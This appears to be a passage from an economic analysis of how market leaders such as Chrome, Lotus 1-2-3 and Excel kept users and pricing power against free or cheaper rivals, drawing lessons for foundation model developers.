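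Chrome's lead on phones also helps it on desktop. Someone who signs in to Chrome with a Google account finds the same passwords, bookmarks and history on a phone and a laptop. Another browser can import most of this in a few minutes, so switching takes little effort, but it also brings little reward because someone who leaves a free browser saves no money. Edge therefore has to be enough better than Chrome to justify the trouble of moving, which is difficult when both browsers use the same engine. Microsoft could pay people to use Edge, but it can't undercut Chrome just by lowering its price, because both browsers are already free.

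The few minutes it takes to switch browsers can be enough to preserve a large market share when every browser is free, but they could not sustain a substantial price. If Google charged $5 a month for Chrome, a user would save $60 a year by moving to Edge, and most people would probably switch.

### Chromium as an open core

Google publishes Chromium under a licence that lets anyone build a competing browser from it. Digital Matters' *Browser Engines in 2026* (2026) lists Edge, Brave, Opera, Vivaldi, Arc, Dia and Samsung's browser among the browsers that use Blink, Chromium's engine. The main alternative engines are Mozilla's Gecko and Apple's WebKit.

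Web developers put the most effort into supporting the browser engines that most of their visitors use. If a site then works badly in Firefox, Firefox users have a reason to switch to Chrome, and as they leave, developers have less reason to fix the problem. This network effect benefits any browser that uses a popular engine, so Microsoft gained the same advantage for Edge by adopting Chromium. The effect therefore helps explain Chrome's lead over Firefox, but almost none of its lead over Edge.

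Google gave away the most expensive part of the browser to develop and kept the Chrome brand and the services tied to a Google account. In 2021 it stopped other Chromium-based browsers from using its synchronisation service, so their makers had to provide one themselves. Giving Microsoft the engine did Chrome little damage. Chrome had 69% of desktop browsing in October 2019, three months before the new Edge appeared, and 66% in September 2026.

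An open-source core has coexisted with one dominant product for more than a decade. Luke Sernau relied on this precedent in his 2023 memo, but the comparison with open-weight models has two weaknesses. First, Google was releasing its code to support its own business, while many open-weight models come from companies trying to weaken the closed leaders. Second, a browser runs on the user's device, while every request to a foundation model adds to someone's computing bill, so keeping the model free is much harder.

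### AI browsers have not yet moved the shares

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a browser called Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Atlas in October. Both use Chromium, and each has a built-in assistant that can answer questions about a page and carry out tasks on it, such as filling in a form.

Neither had visibly changed the market by late 2026. EMARKETER's *Chrome cements dominance as Edge falters in browser race* put Chrome's share across all devices at 65.7% in September 2024, before either existed, and StatCounter put it at 65.6% in September 2026.

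Desktop shares moved more. Chrome's share fell from a record 73.7% in September 2025 to 65.7% a year later, but nearly all of the eight points went to Edge, Safari and Firefox. The combined share of browsers outside the top five rose from about 3.6% to 4.0%, and that group includes many products without AI features.

Some of the fall may also be measurement error. In *Edge and Safari surge on desktop as Chrome slides*, Cubbins (2026) asked whether the September figures reflected a real shift or an "analytics hiccup". The next month Chrome recovered and Edge and Safari fell back (Cubbins, *Fresh stats reveal Chrome bouncing back in desktop browser market share*, 2026). Firefox's gain has lasted longer. It had 5.64% of desktop browsing in November 2026, up from 4.26% a year earlier (Cubbins, *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam*, 2026).

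AI browsers may have more users than these figures suggest. A browser built on Chromium can identify itself to websites as Chrome, and a tracker that relies on that identification will count its users as Chrome's. If many people left Chrome for Atlas or Comet, Chrome's measured 66% share might not fully reflect the loss.

### Where the money comes from

In 1996 internet providers paid Netscape for its browser. Now search companies pay browser makers to be the default search engine, which handles queries typed into the address bar. The US government's antitrust case against Google, which went to trial in 2023, revealed that Google paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks $26.3 billion for default status in 2021. PhoneArena's *Federal judge rules that Google runs a monopoly* reports that Apple received $20 billion from Google in 2022 and that its share of the advertising revenue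 from searches in Safari was 36%.

The two Apple figures give a rough idea of what a browser is worth to a search company. If the whole $20 billion was a 36% share, searches in Safari brought in:

$20 billion ÷ 0.36 ≈ $56 billion

Google kept about $36 billion of this. For every $100 of advertising that Google sells on searches in Safari, it pays Apple $36. When the same person searches in Chrome on a Windows PC, Google pays no outside browser maker. Chrome also protects Google from the risk that a browser maker will choose another search engine, in which case Google might lose the whole $100. Google can therefore justify spending heavily on a browser that earns nothing directly, much as Microsoft could when it was protecting Windows.

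Firefox is one of Chrome's few rivals with an independent engine, but its maker, Mozilla, has no large business to support it and gets most of its revenue from Google. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court thought Mozilla had probably used this money to improve Firefox, although Firefox had too few users for the improvement to affect competition much.

Chrome has led the desktop market for fourteen years and has been free throughout, with Google making its profit from search. This is good evidence that a leader can keep its users when rivals are free and very similar, but it doesn't show that the leader could charge them. Because the rivals are free and switching takes a few minutes, Chrome's price ceiling is what people would pay for whatever they think it does better, and Google has never tested how much that is. A developer of foundation models could copy this strategy only if it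 had another business that a free model would make more profitable, and that business would have to cover the cost of inference as well as training.

### The 2025 ruling and the appeals

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly through exclusive contracts for default placement. The Department of Justice then asked him to make Google sell both Chrome and the Chromium project. AI companies were interested in buying Chrome even though it is free to use. The possible buyers the department had lined up included OpenAI and Perplexity, as well as Yahoo, according to Wccftech's *A Judge Decides It’s An “Overreach” To Require Google To Divest Chrome*.

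Mehta refused to order the sale in September 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he wrote that the government had "overreached", because Google had not used Chrome to impose any of its illegal restrictions. His order instead changes how Google may distribute its products for six years:

- Google may not sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome, its Assistant or its Gemini app.
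- It may not make a phone maker install Chrome or its search engine as a condition of getting the Play Store, Android's main app shop.
- It may still pay for default placement, but may not make the payments conditional on keeping a product in place for more than a year.
- It must share some search data with qualified competitors.

The Play Store rule could weaken Chrome's hold on Android, but phone makers free to choose another browser may still prefer Chrome, especially if Google pays for the placement. Mehta also declined to require choice screens, which ask users to pick a search engine, because he had seen no proof that they increase competition.

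Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government, thinks the order is far too weak. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that judges in two cases found that Google broke the law but let it keep the tools it uses against competitors. The second case, over advertising technology, ended in September 2026, when the judge also refused to break up the company.

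Both sides have appealed against Mehta's decisions. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 federal enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopoly but stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others. The states also want a ban on payments for defaults. They argue that without one Google can use the gains from its past conduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. In October Google asked the court to overturn the monopoly verdict, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Department of Justice and Google had jointly requested a hearing as soon as 9 December, so the case was still undecided at the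 start of that month.

Mehta allowed the payments to continue because he expected a ban to do serious and sometimes "crippling" harm to the companies that receive them. In the browser market, a ban could perversely favor Google, which would save billions of dollars a year and keep the users who would have chosen its search engine anyway. Mozilla could lose most of the money it uses to develop Firefox.

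## How VisiCalc and Lotus 1-2-3 lost the spreadsheet market

Spreadsheets show how much a market leader can charge when customers have a cheaper alternative. Browsers can't, because Chrome and its rivals are all free. For most of the 1980s, the leading spreadsheet program had a list price of about $500 and outsold much cheaper programs that did much the same work. Lotus 1-2-3 took the lead from VisiCalc in 1983 and lost it to Microsoft Excel in the early 1990s, and neither newcomer was cheaper than the program it replaced.

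### From VisiCalc to 1-2-3

Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston created VisiCalc, which came out for the Apple II in 1979. It was a grid of numbers and formulas, and changing one number updated every result that depended on it. By 1982 it had a list price of $250 and ran on many kinds of computer, according to *Major Markets*, the chapter on spreadsheets in Liebowitz and Margolis's *Winners, Losers & Microsoft*.

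Lotus Development launched 1-2-3 in January 1983 at $495, almost twice VisiCalc's price, and by October it was outselling VisiCalc. Both programs ran on the IBM PC, but 1-2-3 was faster and could draw charts and handle simple databases (Zisman, *Excel 5*, 1994). The PC was still new, so many buyers were probably choosing their first spreadsheet and had no VisiCalc files to give up. Lotus bought VisiCalc, withdrew it in 1985 and offered its users upgrades to 1-2-3.

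Lotus 1-2-3, the new market leader, soon faced cheaper rivals. IBM sold a spreadsheet for $80, and several small companies sold near-copies of 1-2-3 for much less than the original. Lotus kept its list price near $500. According to Mann's *How to choose the best spreadsheet program* (1992), for years about 70% of buyers still chose 1-2-3.

Much of 1-2-3's advantage came from work that customers had already done with it. Users could save a series of commands as a macro and replay it with a keystroke, and businesses came to depend on macros that other spreadsheets could not run. Other software companies wrote add-ins for 1-2-3 and made their own programs read its files. Someone who bought a different spreadsheet could lose the use of these macros, add-ins and compatible programs, and the ability to swap files with colleagues.

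### What compatibility was worth

Two studies estimated how much more buyers paid for a spreadsheet that was compatible with 1-2-3. Compatible and incompatible programs usually differ in other ways too, so both studies used a hedonic price regression, which treats a product's price as the combined value of its features. For example, with prices for enough houses that differ in size, location and gardens, a statistician can estimate how much a garden adds by finding the feature values that come closest to reproducing all the prices.

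The economist Neil Gandal (1994), in *Hedonic price indexes for spreadsheets and an empirical test*, collected the list prices and features of spreadsheets for IBM-compatible PCs from annual industry reports for 1986 to 1991. This gave him 91 observations, each covering one product in one year. In simplified form, his preferred equation was:

ln(price) = base + 0.66 × (compatible with Lotus files) + 0.46 × (made by Lotus) + value of other features + effect of the year

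Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the price, each feature multiplies the price instead of adding a fixed sum. File compatibility multiplied the price by e^0.66, or about 1.93, a premium of about 93%.

| Feature | Coefficient | Price premium |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible with Lotus files | 0.66 | 93% |
| Links to outside databases | 0.57 | 77% |
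| Draws pie, bar and line graphs | 0.52 | 68% |
| Made by Lotus | 0.46 | 58% |

According to these estimates, an incompatible program worth $100 would sell for $193 if it could exchange files with 1-2-3, and for $306 if it was also a Lotus product. Rivals responded to the premium by making their programs compatible, and the share of spreadsheets that were compatible with Lotus files rose from 42% in the 1986 data to 88% by 1989.

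Gandal used list prices, but shops often charged much less. He found discounted prices for 25 observations, and the average discount was similar for expensive programs (40%) and cheap ones (42%), so discounts probably did not create the premium for compatible programs. As an extreme case, he then assumed that shops sold every compatible program at half its list price and took only 30% off the others. The premium shrank to about 38% but remained statistically significant.

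A harder problem is that compatible programs also tended to have graphs and larger worksheets. If they were better in other ways that the industry reports did not record, the 93% estimate would include some of the effect of that extra quality. The estimate is therefore uncertain, although compatibility clearly seems to have been valuable.

In *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software* (1996), Erik Brynjolfsson and Chris Kemerer studied the prices of products sold from 1987 to 1992. Programs that used Lotus's menu layout cost 46% more on average than programs that did not. A 1% larger installed base (the number of copies already in use) was associated with a 0.75% higher price. If that relationship held over a wide range, a program with twice as many users as an otherwise identical one could sell for about 68% more (2^0.75 ≈ 1.68). But good programs attract more users and also sell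 for higher prices, so some of this effect may come from differences in quality that the model did not account for. Brynjolfsson and Kemerer also warn that their exact figures varied with the sample and the form of the equation.

Both studies also tracked the price of a spreadsheet with a fixed set of features. Gandal found that it fell by about 15% a year, and Brynjolfsson and Kemerer found that it fell by 16%. *Product Strategies for Packaged Software* (Mayo and Young, 1993), a master's thesis that Brynjolfsson and Kemerer supervised, put the fall at 10.4% a year from 1985 to 1992.

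The price customers paid for a spreadsheet hardly changed for much of this time, even though they were getting much more for their money. According to Liebowitz's figures, published by the Independent Institute, the average wholesale price was $213 in 1986 and $210 in 1990. Sellers can therefore have strong pricing power while the quality-adjusted price falls.

### Borland's copy of the Lotus menus

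The software company Borland released a spreadsheet, Quattro, in 1987. A PC Magazine reviewer said it offered more than 1-2-3 at less than half the price. Its successor, Quattro Pro, had a list price close to that of 1-2-3, but the average price Borland received was lower.

To win over Lotus's customers, Borland gave its programs an optional second set of menus that was virtually identical to Lotus's. Lotus 1-2-3 had 469 commands in more than 50 menus. Borland wrote its own code but copied the names and arrangement of the commands, so that people could switch without learning new commands or rewriting their macros. Similarly, some AI companies make their APIs accept requests written for a competitor's API.

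Lotus had already won copyright suits against two other companies that imitated 1-2-3 when it sued Borland in July 1990. The trial court ruled for Lotus because the menu commands could have had other names, such as "Clone" or "Duplicate" instead of "Copy". The court also stopped Borland from selling a later version of its spreadsheet that had dropped the Lotus menus but could still run Lotus macros. Lotus wanted $300 million in damages, enough to threaten Borland's survival, according to Brown's *Copyright Ruling Against Borland Overturned*.

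An appeals court reversed the decision in March 1995. Judge Stahl (1995), in *Lotus Development Corporation v. Borland International, Inc*, held that the menu commands were a "method of operation", which American copyright law does not protect. People used the commands to operate the program, much as they use the controls of a car, so he reasoned that the commands were unprotected even though Lotus could have chosen other words. The ruling did not allow competitors to copy Lotus's code.

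In *Lotus Development Corp. v. Borland International, Inc.* (1996), the Supreme Court split four to four, which left the appeals court's ruling for Borland in place but set no national precedent. No other federal appeals court has adopted that ruling since, according to the Mass Law Blog. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision for Google against Oracle gave makers of compatible software more reassurance (*The Supreme Court Decides that Compatible Software is Still Legal*, Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2021).

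Borland's victory came too late to help its spreadsheet business. It had already sold Quattro Pro to Novell in 1994, and by then Excel had overtaken 1-2-3. While 1-2-3 led the market, a company that copied its menus risked a ruinous lawsuit, so copyright probably helped Lotus keep its price up.

Even so, Quattro competed with 1-2-3 for years. It was cheaper and largely compatible, and most reviewers preferred it. It narrowed 1-2-3's lead in unit sales from about 7 to 1 in 1988 to 2 to 1 in 1995, but never overtook it. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that customers willing to take the trouble of leaving 1-2-3 preferred to go straight to the best program, Excel. Microsoft could also produce as many copies as these customers wanted without raising its price. A developer of foundation models can't count on doing the same when computing capacity is scarce.

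### How Excel took the lead

Microsoft released Excel for Apple's Macintosh in 1985 and for PCs in late 1987. The PC version cost $495, the same as 1-2-3, and PC Magazine's *A new face for spreadsheets* (1987) judged it the more powerful program. It ran only under Windows, which then ran on top of DOS, the PC's older text-based operating system. Few people used Windows before version 3.0 in 1990, and many PCs lacked a mouse or enough memory to run Excel well.

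To measure quality, Liebowitz and Margolis collected magazine reviews and counted how often each spreadsheet won a comparison or a reviewer named it the best available. Over ten years Excel won most often, Quattro had a fair number of wins between 1989 and 1994, and 1-2-3 won once. (They left out another win for 1-2-3 because that comparison did not include Excel.)

Excel also depended on better hardware. In September 1988 *Personal Computing* ranked it first for practicality but gave it 1.3 for performance, when the other programs averaged about 7. Excel was the slowest in five of seven speed tests. This weakness mattered less as PCs got faster, while 1-2-3 still lacked many of Excel's features.

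Lotus made the change easier for Microsoft by preparing for the wrong platform. It invested in a graphical version of 1-2-3 for OS/2, an operating system that few people used, and its first Windows version was several years late, as *Lotus 1-2-3 R. 4* describes. It released its most original new spreadsheet, Improv, on the expensive NeXT computer, which also failed. Microsoft wrote Excel for OS/2 too, but it already had years of experience writing graphical software for the Macintosh.

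In 1991 Lotus still had 66% of spreadsheet revenue and Microsoft had 19%, according to *Ain't it "suite"?* (Gandal, Markovich and Riordan, 2018). But Lotus earned most of its revenue from DOS programs, and Microsoft earned more than twice as much as Lotus from Windows spreadsheets.

Switching costs slowed the shift to Excel but did not prevent it. In May 1992, *Compute!* advised people moving from the DOS version of 1-2-3 to consider Lotus's Windows version, and told other Windows users to look at Excel. *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, reports that Excel's share rose by an average of eight percentage points a year, and argues that it took two disappointing generations of 1-2-3 to convince customers that Lotus would not catch up.

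They also use this steady rise to question whether network effects mattered much. If network effects were strong, they argue, Excel should have grown slowly while it was small and faster once people expected it to win. They dismiss the existing measurements of network effects in software as "very limited and suspect". But their argument from Excel's growth assumes that each program had its own network. Most spreadsheets could exchange files with 1-2-3 by 1989, so someone who bought a rival program could still share work with Lotus users. This compatibility would weaken any sudden swing towards Excel, even if buyers cared a great deal about sharing files. Excel's steady growth is therefore fairly weak evidence against Gandal's results.

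The reviews and Excel's earlier success on the Macintosh are better evidence that Excel did not win just because Microsoft owned Windows. Still, a company that makes an operating system has a good reason to write applications for it before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Lotus had more to lose by neglecting DOS, which most of its customers used.

### What the Office bundle added

Another explanation is that Microsoft won by selling Excel together with its word processor, Word, in the Office suite. Unit sales of Windows programs from the three main companies, collected by Gandal and colleagues, show how quickly suites took over:

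| Year | Spreadsheets sold separately | Office suites |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 3.4 million | 0.6 million |
| 1993 | 4.6 million | 3.2 million |
| 1994 | 5.0 million | 7.7 million |
| 1996 | 3.1 million | 26.8 million |
| 1998 | 2.0 million | 38.8 million |

Office suites were still a small business in 1992, when Excel passed 1-2-3 in a ranking by readers of *PC World*. Bundling therefore came too late to explain most of Excel's early gains, but it could have made Microsoft's lead much harder to reverse.

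Gandal and colleagues built a statistical model of how people chose between the programs and used it to simulate the market with and without Microsoft's suite. They estimated that the average buyer valued a suite at $23.40 more than its spreadsheet and word processor separately, because the programs worked together and came with extras such as presentation software. Someone who combined 1-2-3 with Word didn't get this added value. Microsoft's bundle therefore reduced the amount Lotus could charge for 1-2-3 to customers who wanted both kinds of program, even if Excel was no better.

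The people who valued spreadsheets most also tended to value word processors. Bundling brought in customers who might otherwise have bought one program or none. In a simulation of 1995 in which Lotus sold only a spreadsheet and WordPerfect only a word processor, introducing Microsoft's suite changed the results as follows:

- Microsoft's profit rose by 79%.
- Consumers' benefit, after subtracting what they paid, rose by 36%.
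- Lotus's profit from its spreadsheet fell by more than a third.

These figures are rough because the model had only 62 observations and most of its main estimates, including the effect of price, were not statistically significant. It also implies that each copy of Office cost Microsoft about $226 to supply, which seems very high even with packaging, distribution and telephone support. In repeat simulations with many other plausible estimates, consumers nearly always gained from the suite, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

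A bundle's success also depended on the quality of its programs. Lotus began selling a Windows suite in late 1992 and WordPerfect followed in 1993, but reviewers generally preferred Microsoft's programs and the way they worked together. Quality and bundling reinforced each other, and by 1998 Microsoft dominated office software.

### Prices after Lotus

The average wholesale price of a spreadsheet fell from $177 in 1991 to $47 in 1997, even though defeating its main rivals might have let Microsoft raise its prices. Liebowitz saw this as part of a pattern. Between 1988 and 1995, prices fell by an average of 65% in ten software categories where Microsoft had a product and by 15% in five where it did not.

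Microsoft may have chosen categories where prices were about to fall anyway, so this comparison can't prove that Microsoft caused the difference. Its pricing after it took the lead is more informative. Microsoft Publisher had 60% of the market for simple desktop publishing software by 1992, and Microsoft then cut its wholesale price from $120 to $60 over four years. Microsoft also charged less for Excel on the Macintosh, where it was dominant by 1989, than on PCs, where it was still trying to catch Lotus. Liebowitz and Margolis think the company kept prices low because it feared losing its lead as Lotus had.

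But the low spreadsheet price doesn't show that Microsoft had little pricing power, because by 1997 it was mainly selling Office, and customers who paid less for Excel were often paying for Word as well. Software was also getting cheaper before Microsoft took over. *Hedonic Price Indexes for Personal Computer Operating Systems and Productivity Suites*, which uses shop prices advertised between 1984 and 2000, found that the quality-adjusted price of suites fell by about 13–16% a year. The quality-adjusted price of spreadsheets had fallen at a similar rate while Lotus was ahead.

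### When the platform changed

Lotus could charge more on DOS than on newer platforms. In an earlier version of their study, Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1993) estimated that customers paid $272 more for a Lotus spreadsheet on DOS than for a similar program from another company. On other platforms, the premium was only $65.

Part of the difference may reflect the poor quality of Lotus's first graphical programs, which a list of features would not fully capture. But the move to Windows also gave customers less reason to pay extra. They had to learn a new way of working even if they stayed with Lotus, and their add-ins for the DOS program might no longer be useful. Since they faced much of this disruption anyway, switching to Excel added little to it.

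VisiCalc had lost its lead in a similar way, when the IBM PC brought in new customers and 1-2-3 made better use of the machine. Lotus then held its price for most of a decade, although competing programs were cheaper, could read 1-2-3 files and sometimes got better reviews. Owning the standard gave Lotus pricing power, but only while customers stayed on the platform where they had learned 1-2-3. Microsoft took the lead when the platform next changed, and Excel has since kept it against free rivals.

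## Excel against free office software

Excel has competed with free office software since 2000. Microsoft still charges companies between $84 and $720 per employee per year for the main subscriptions that include it. Unlike Chrome, Excel has kept both its users and a substantial price, which makes it the strongest case of a paid product surviving free competition.

### Free rivals since 2000

Sun Microsystems, a maker of servers and workstations, bought the German office suite StarOffice in 1999 and gave it away. The next year it published the source code, which became OpenOffice. After Oracle bought Sun in 2010, many of the developers left and used the same code to create LibreOffice, which is now the main free suite that people install on their own computers. In 2006 Google launched the online spreadsheet now called Google Sheets. It lacked many of Excel's features, but it let several people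 edit a sheet at the same time in their browsers, something Excel then handled badly.

There is no reliable count of how many people use each program. The available figures measure different things:

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fonts found on German PCs, January 2010 | Microsoft Office on 72%, OpenOffice on about 21% | Some PCs had both, and people may not use what they install |
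| LibreOffice's own estimate | About 200 million users | Users do not have to register |
| Google's count for its whole suite | More than 3 billion users | Includes people who use only Gmail |
| Microsoft's paid business seats, early 2026 | More than 450 million | Includes staff who rarely open Excel |

Some market trackers put Google's suite level with Microsoft's or ahead of it, but they count each customer once, whether it is a two-person shop or a bank.

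Microsoft's lead is much clearer in revenue and profit. In the year to June 2025, it took in about $88 billion from the business versions of Office and Microsoft 365 (the subscription that now includes Office) and about $7 billion from the consumer versions. The division that sells them also includes LinkedIn and other business software, and its operating profit was about 58% of revenue. This is a stricter measure than gross margin because it also subtracts research and overheads. Microsoft reported that the division's revenue reached $33.0 billion in July to September 2025, 17% more than a year earlier. Excel's share of Microsoft's revenue is unknown because Microsoft sells it mostly as part of a bundle.

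Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* also shows that revenue from the business subscriptions was 15% higher than a year earlier at constant exchange rates, while the number of seats was only 6% higher. Each seat therefore brought in about 8% more. Some of that increase came from customers who chose more expensive plans or added AI features, so higher prices for the same product account for only part of it.

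### What happened when Microsoft raised its prices

Microsoft raised its American consumer prices in January 2025, when it added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the subscriptions. It had made a similar increase in Australia in October 2024, and it raised business prices in July 2026. The table lists the American consumer prices, the Australian consumer prices from Neilson (2025), *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges*, and the business list prices from Office Watch's *Microsoft Announces Global Microsoft 365 Price Increases*.

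| Plan | Old price per year | New price per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, US | $70 | $100 | 43% |
| Family, US | $100 | $130 | 30% |
| Personal, Australia | A$109 | A$159 | 46% |
| Family, Australia | A$139 | A$179 | 29% |
| Business Basic | $72 | $84 | 17% |
| Business Standard | $150 | $168 | 12% |
| Business Premium | $264 | $264 | None |
| Office 365 E3 | $276 | $312 | 13% |
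| Microsoft 365 E3 | $432 | $468 | 8% |
| Microsoft 365 E5 | $684 | $720 | 5% |

A price increase from $70 to $100 raises revenue unless at least 30% of subscribers leave. Microsoft does not publish cancellation figures, but its consumer subscribers rose from 86.3 million at the end of 2024 to 89.0 million in June 2025. Subscriber growth slowed a little, so the higher price may have driven some people away or discouraged new ones. Consumer subscription revenue in July to September 2025 was 26% higher than a year earlier, a much faster rise than in subscriber numbers. By 2026, revenue growth had slowed to 17% as the year-earlier figures began to include the higher price, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

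Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft in October 2025. Its *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they must either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft did not mention a third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price. The regulator believes many customers would have chosen that plan, according to JURIST's *Australia Competition and Consumer Commission sues Microsoft for misleading consumers* (2025). The ACCC asked for compensation for customers and for penalties, which can exceed A$50 million if the company gained enough from the conduct. Microsoft apologised that November and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to Classic.

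Britain's competition regulator opened its own investigation in July 2026. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same concern about a hidden Classic plan, and *UK regulator probes Microsoft over copilot pricing* (The News International, 2026) adds that the investigation covers both personal and family customers.

If the allegations are true, the price increase is weak evidence of how much customers valued Copilot, but still fairly good evidence of how much they valued Office. Customers who believed they had to pay or leave could have switched to LibreOffice or Google Sheets for free, but most paid. Some of them probably never read the email and let the subscription renew, which is a weaker kind of loyalty. Copilot also costs Microsoft money to run, so not all of the extra revenue was profit.

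The price increase for businesses is too recent to judge. Microsoft said existing customers would pay the new prices from their first renewal after 1 July 2026, so a company that renewed for a year in June has until mid-2027 to decide whether to pay them. Office Watch also points out that many large customers pay less than the list price. Microsoft (2025) justified the increase by pointing to the features it was adding, including AI chat and more security and device-management tools.

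TechInformed's *Microsoft to raise Microsoft 365 business prices* reports that the increases were steepest for small businesses and frontline workers, such as shop staff. The cheapest plan for frontline workers went up by a third. Microsoft did not raise the price of Business Premium, so upgrading to it from Business Standard costs an extra $96 a year, down from $114.

### Why a free program is expensive to adopt

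Suppose a company pays $150 a year per employee for Business Standard, the price before July 2026, and could replace it with free software. Each employee would need 10 hours of retraining, and an hour of their time costs $40.

payback time = one-off cost ÷ yearly saving = (10 × $40) ÷ $150 ≈ 2.7 years

At the new price of $168, the payback time falls to 2.4 years. A company that requires payback within two years would stay until the subscription cost $200, so Microsoft could raise the price another 19% without losing that customer.

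Macros make it harder to leave Excel. LibreOffice can run only some Excel macros, and Google Sheets uses a different programming language. If the company has 200 employees, retraining them costs $80,000 and dropping the licences saves $30,000 a year. Rewriting its macros might take 500 hours at $100 an hour, which would add $50,000 and bring the payback period to 4.3 years. Add-ins, such as those that connect Excel to a bank's market data or a company's accounts, may have no equivalent.

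Even a small loss of productivity can erase the saving. At $40 an hour, $150 pays for 3.75 hours of work. If the free program adds more than about five minutes of work per employee each week, the company never recovers its money.

Files often cause such delays. LibreOffice and Google Sheets open Excel files, but complicated ones can lose formatting or behave differently, so someone has to check the important ones. A company can retrain its staff, but its accountants, banks and customers will keep sending it Excel files. This is the same network effect that let Lotus charge more in the 1980s. Compatible rivals have weakened it, but a program that opens 99% of Excel files correctly still causes trouble for a company that exchanges hundreds of them.

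Another obstacle is that the Microsoft subscription covers much more than Excel. Zurich's city government and Bern University of Applied Sciences examined whether the city could move to openDesk, an open-source office suite backed by the German government. Stadt Zürich's *Evaluierung von «openDesk» als Second-Source-Lösung für Microsoft 365* (2026) found that openDesk covered most everyday office work, including basic spreadsheets, email and video calls. But the city's Microsoft licences also included telephony, security software and the tools that manage its computers and phones. The city would have to find and connect separate replacements for all of these. Bern University of Applied Sciences' *openDesk Evaluation for City of Zurich* names this close integration as a cause of lock-in and of weaker control over costs.

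The bundle also weakens a free spreadsheet's price advantage. If a company replaces Excel but still needs Microsoft's email and security tools, it may have to keep the same subscription and save nothing. For that customer, using Excel costs no more than using LibreOffice. A free rival then has to replace the whole bundle, or be so much better than Excel that people switch even though they have already paid for it.

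### Munich's move to Linux and back

Munich's council decided in 2003 to replace Windows and Microsoft Office on about 14,000 city computers with the free operating system Linux and the free office suite OpenOffice. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had visited the mayor to try to change his mind, and the company had cut its offer by about a third. The city still chose Linux because it wanted to depend less on one supplier. Microsoft kept most customers at its usual prices, but it offered a large discount to one that credibly threatened to leave.

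The move took about ten years. In 2012 the city put its cost at about €23 million and estimated that staying with Microsoft would have cost €34 million. A Hewlett-Packard study for Microsoft reached the opposite conclusion, but the city disputed it. Both sides compared the actual project with a hypothetical one, and their results depended heavily on their assumptions about upgrades and staff costs.

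Staff complained about poor compatibility with files from outside, and some departments kept Windows computers for specialised programs. In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, with the new workstations expected to cost about €50 million. Accenture consultants had found that many of the city's problems came from its fragmented IT departments, so a better-run project might have lasted. A new mayor who had been sceptical of Linux since taking office also made the reversal more likely.

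Munich showed that a large organisation could run on free office software for years. But it had to keep exchanging files with organisations that had not switched, and it needed political support that lasted longer than one mayor's time in office.

### Schleswig-Holstein's move to LibreOffice

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is attempting a bigger migration, with plans to move 60,000 computers away from Microsoft and other large technology companies, according to Niemeyer's *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (2026). The programme covers office software, email, file sharing and eventually Windows. The Drop Times' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT* describes a staged introduction.

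The state's Microsoft Office licences were due to expire in October 2025, and it wanted to renew as few as possible, c't (2025) reported. At the time, it was moving about 2,500 mailboxes a week off Microsoft's email system. By the end of 2025, almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had LibreOffice, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. The rest still needed Word or Excel because specialised government programs depended on them.

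The state's digital ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and a similar sum each year afterwards, and to spend a one-off €9 million in 2026. The savings would cover that spending in about seven months. *Open Source*, a set of conference slides by the minister, Dirk Schrödter (2026), dates the €15 million saving to 2025 instead. Whichever year is right, the whole project would take longer than seven months to pay for itself, because the €9 million covers only 2026, when most staff had already moved to LibreOffice, and does not appear to include working time lost during the change.

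Opposition politicians dispute how well the new software works. Kianusch Stender, a Social Democrat, said that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with it. The liberal deputy Bernd Buchholz complained in a parliamentary question, Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive* (2025), that the replacement for Microsoft's note-taking program still lacked functions a year after the government learned of the gaps. ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reported in October 2026 that 49% of state employees rated the change positively.

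The government has continued regardless. By September 2026 it had moved more than 200 employees of the State Chancellery, the premier's office, from Windows to Linux, according to heise online (2026). That July, the neighbouring state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern announced similar plans that could eventually cover more than 50,000 staff (Tageblatt, *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern verabschiedet sich von Microsoft*, 2026). Hamburg has been slower. It wanted to leave Microsoft in 2020 and was trying again six years later, according to Mehammer's *Hamburg prøver igjen å bryte med Microsoft* (2026).

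Swiss estimates are much less encouraging. Netzwoche's *So aufwändig wird die Microsoft-365-Ablösung für Schweizer Verwaltungen* (2026) summarises a study of moving to openDesk, which consultants at Eraneos carried out for Digitale Verwaltung Schweiz, the body that coordinates digital government in Switzerland. An administration with 6,000 employees would face a one-off cost of 25–30 million francs, or about 4,200–5,000 francs per employee. One with 1,500 employees would need at least 9 million, or 6,000 per employee. The one-off cost equals seven to eight years of payments to Microsoft, so the move would take at least seven years to pay for itself even if the replacement cost nothing to run.

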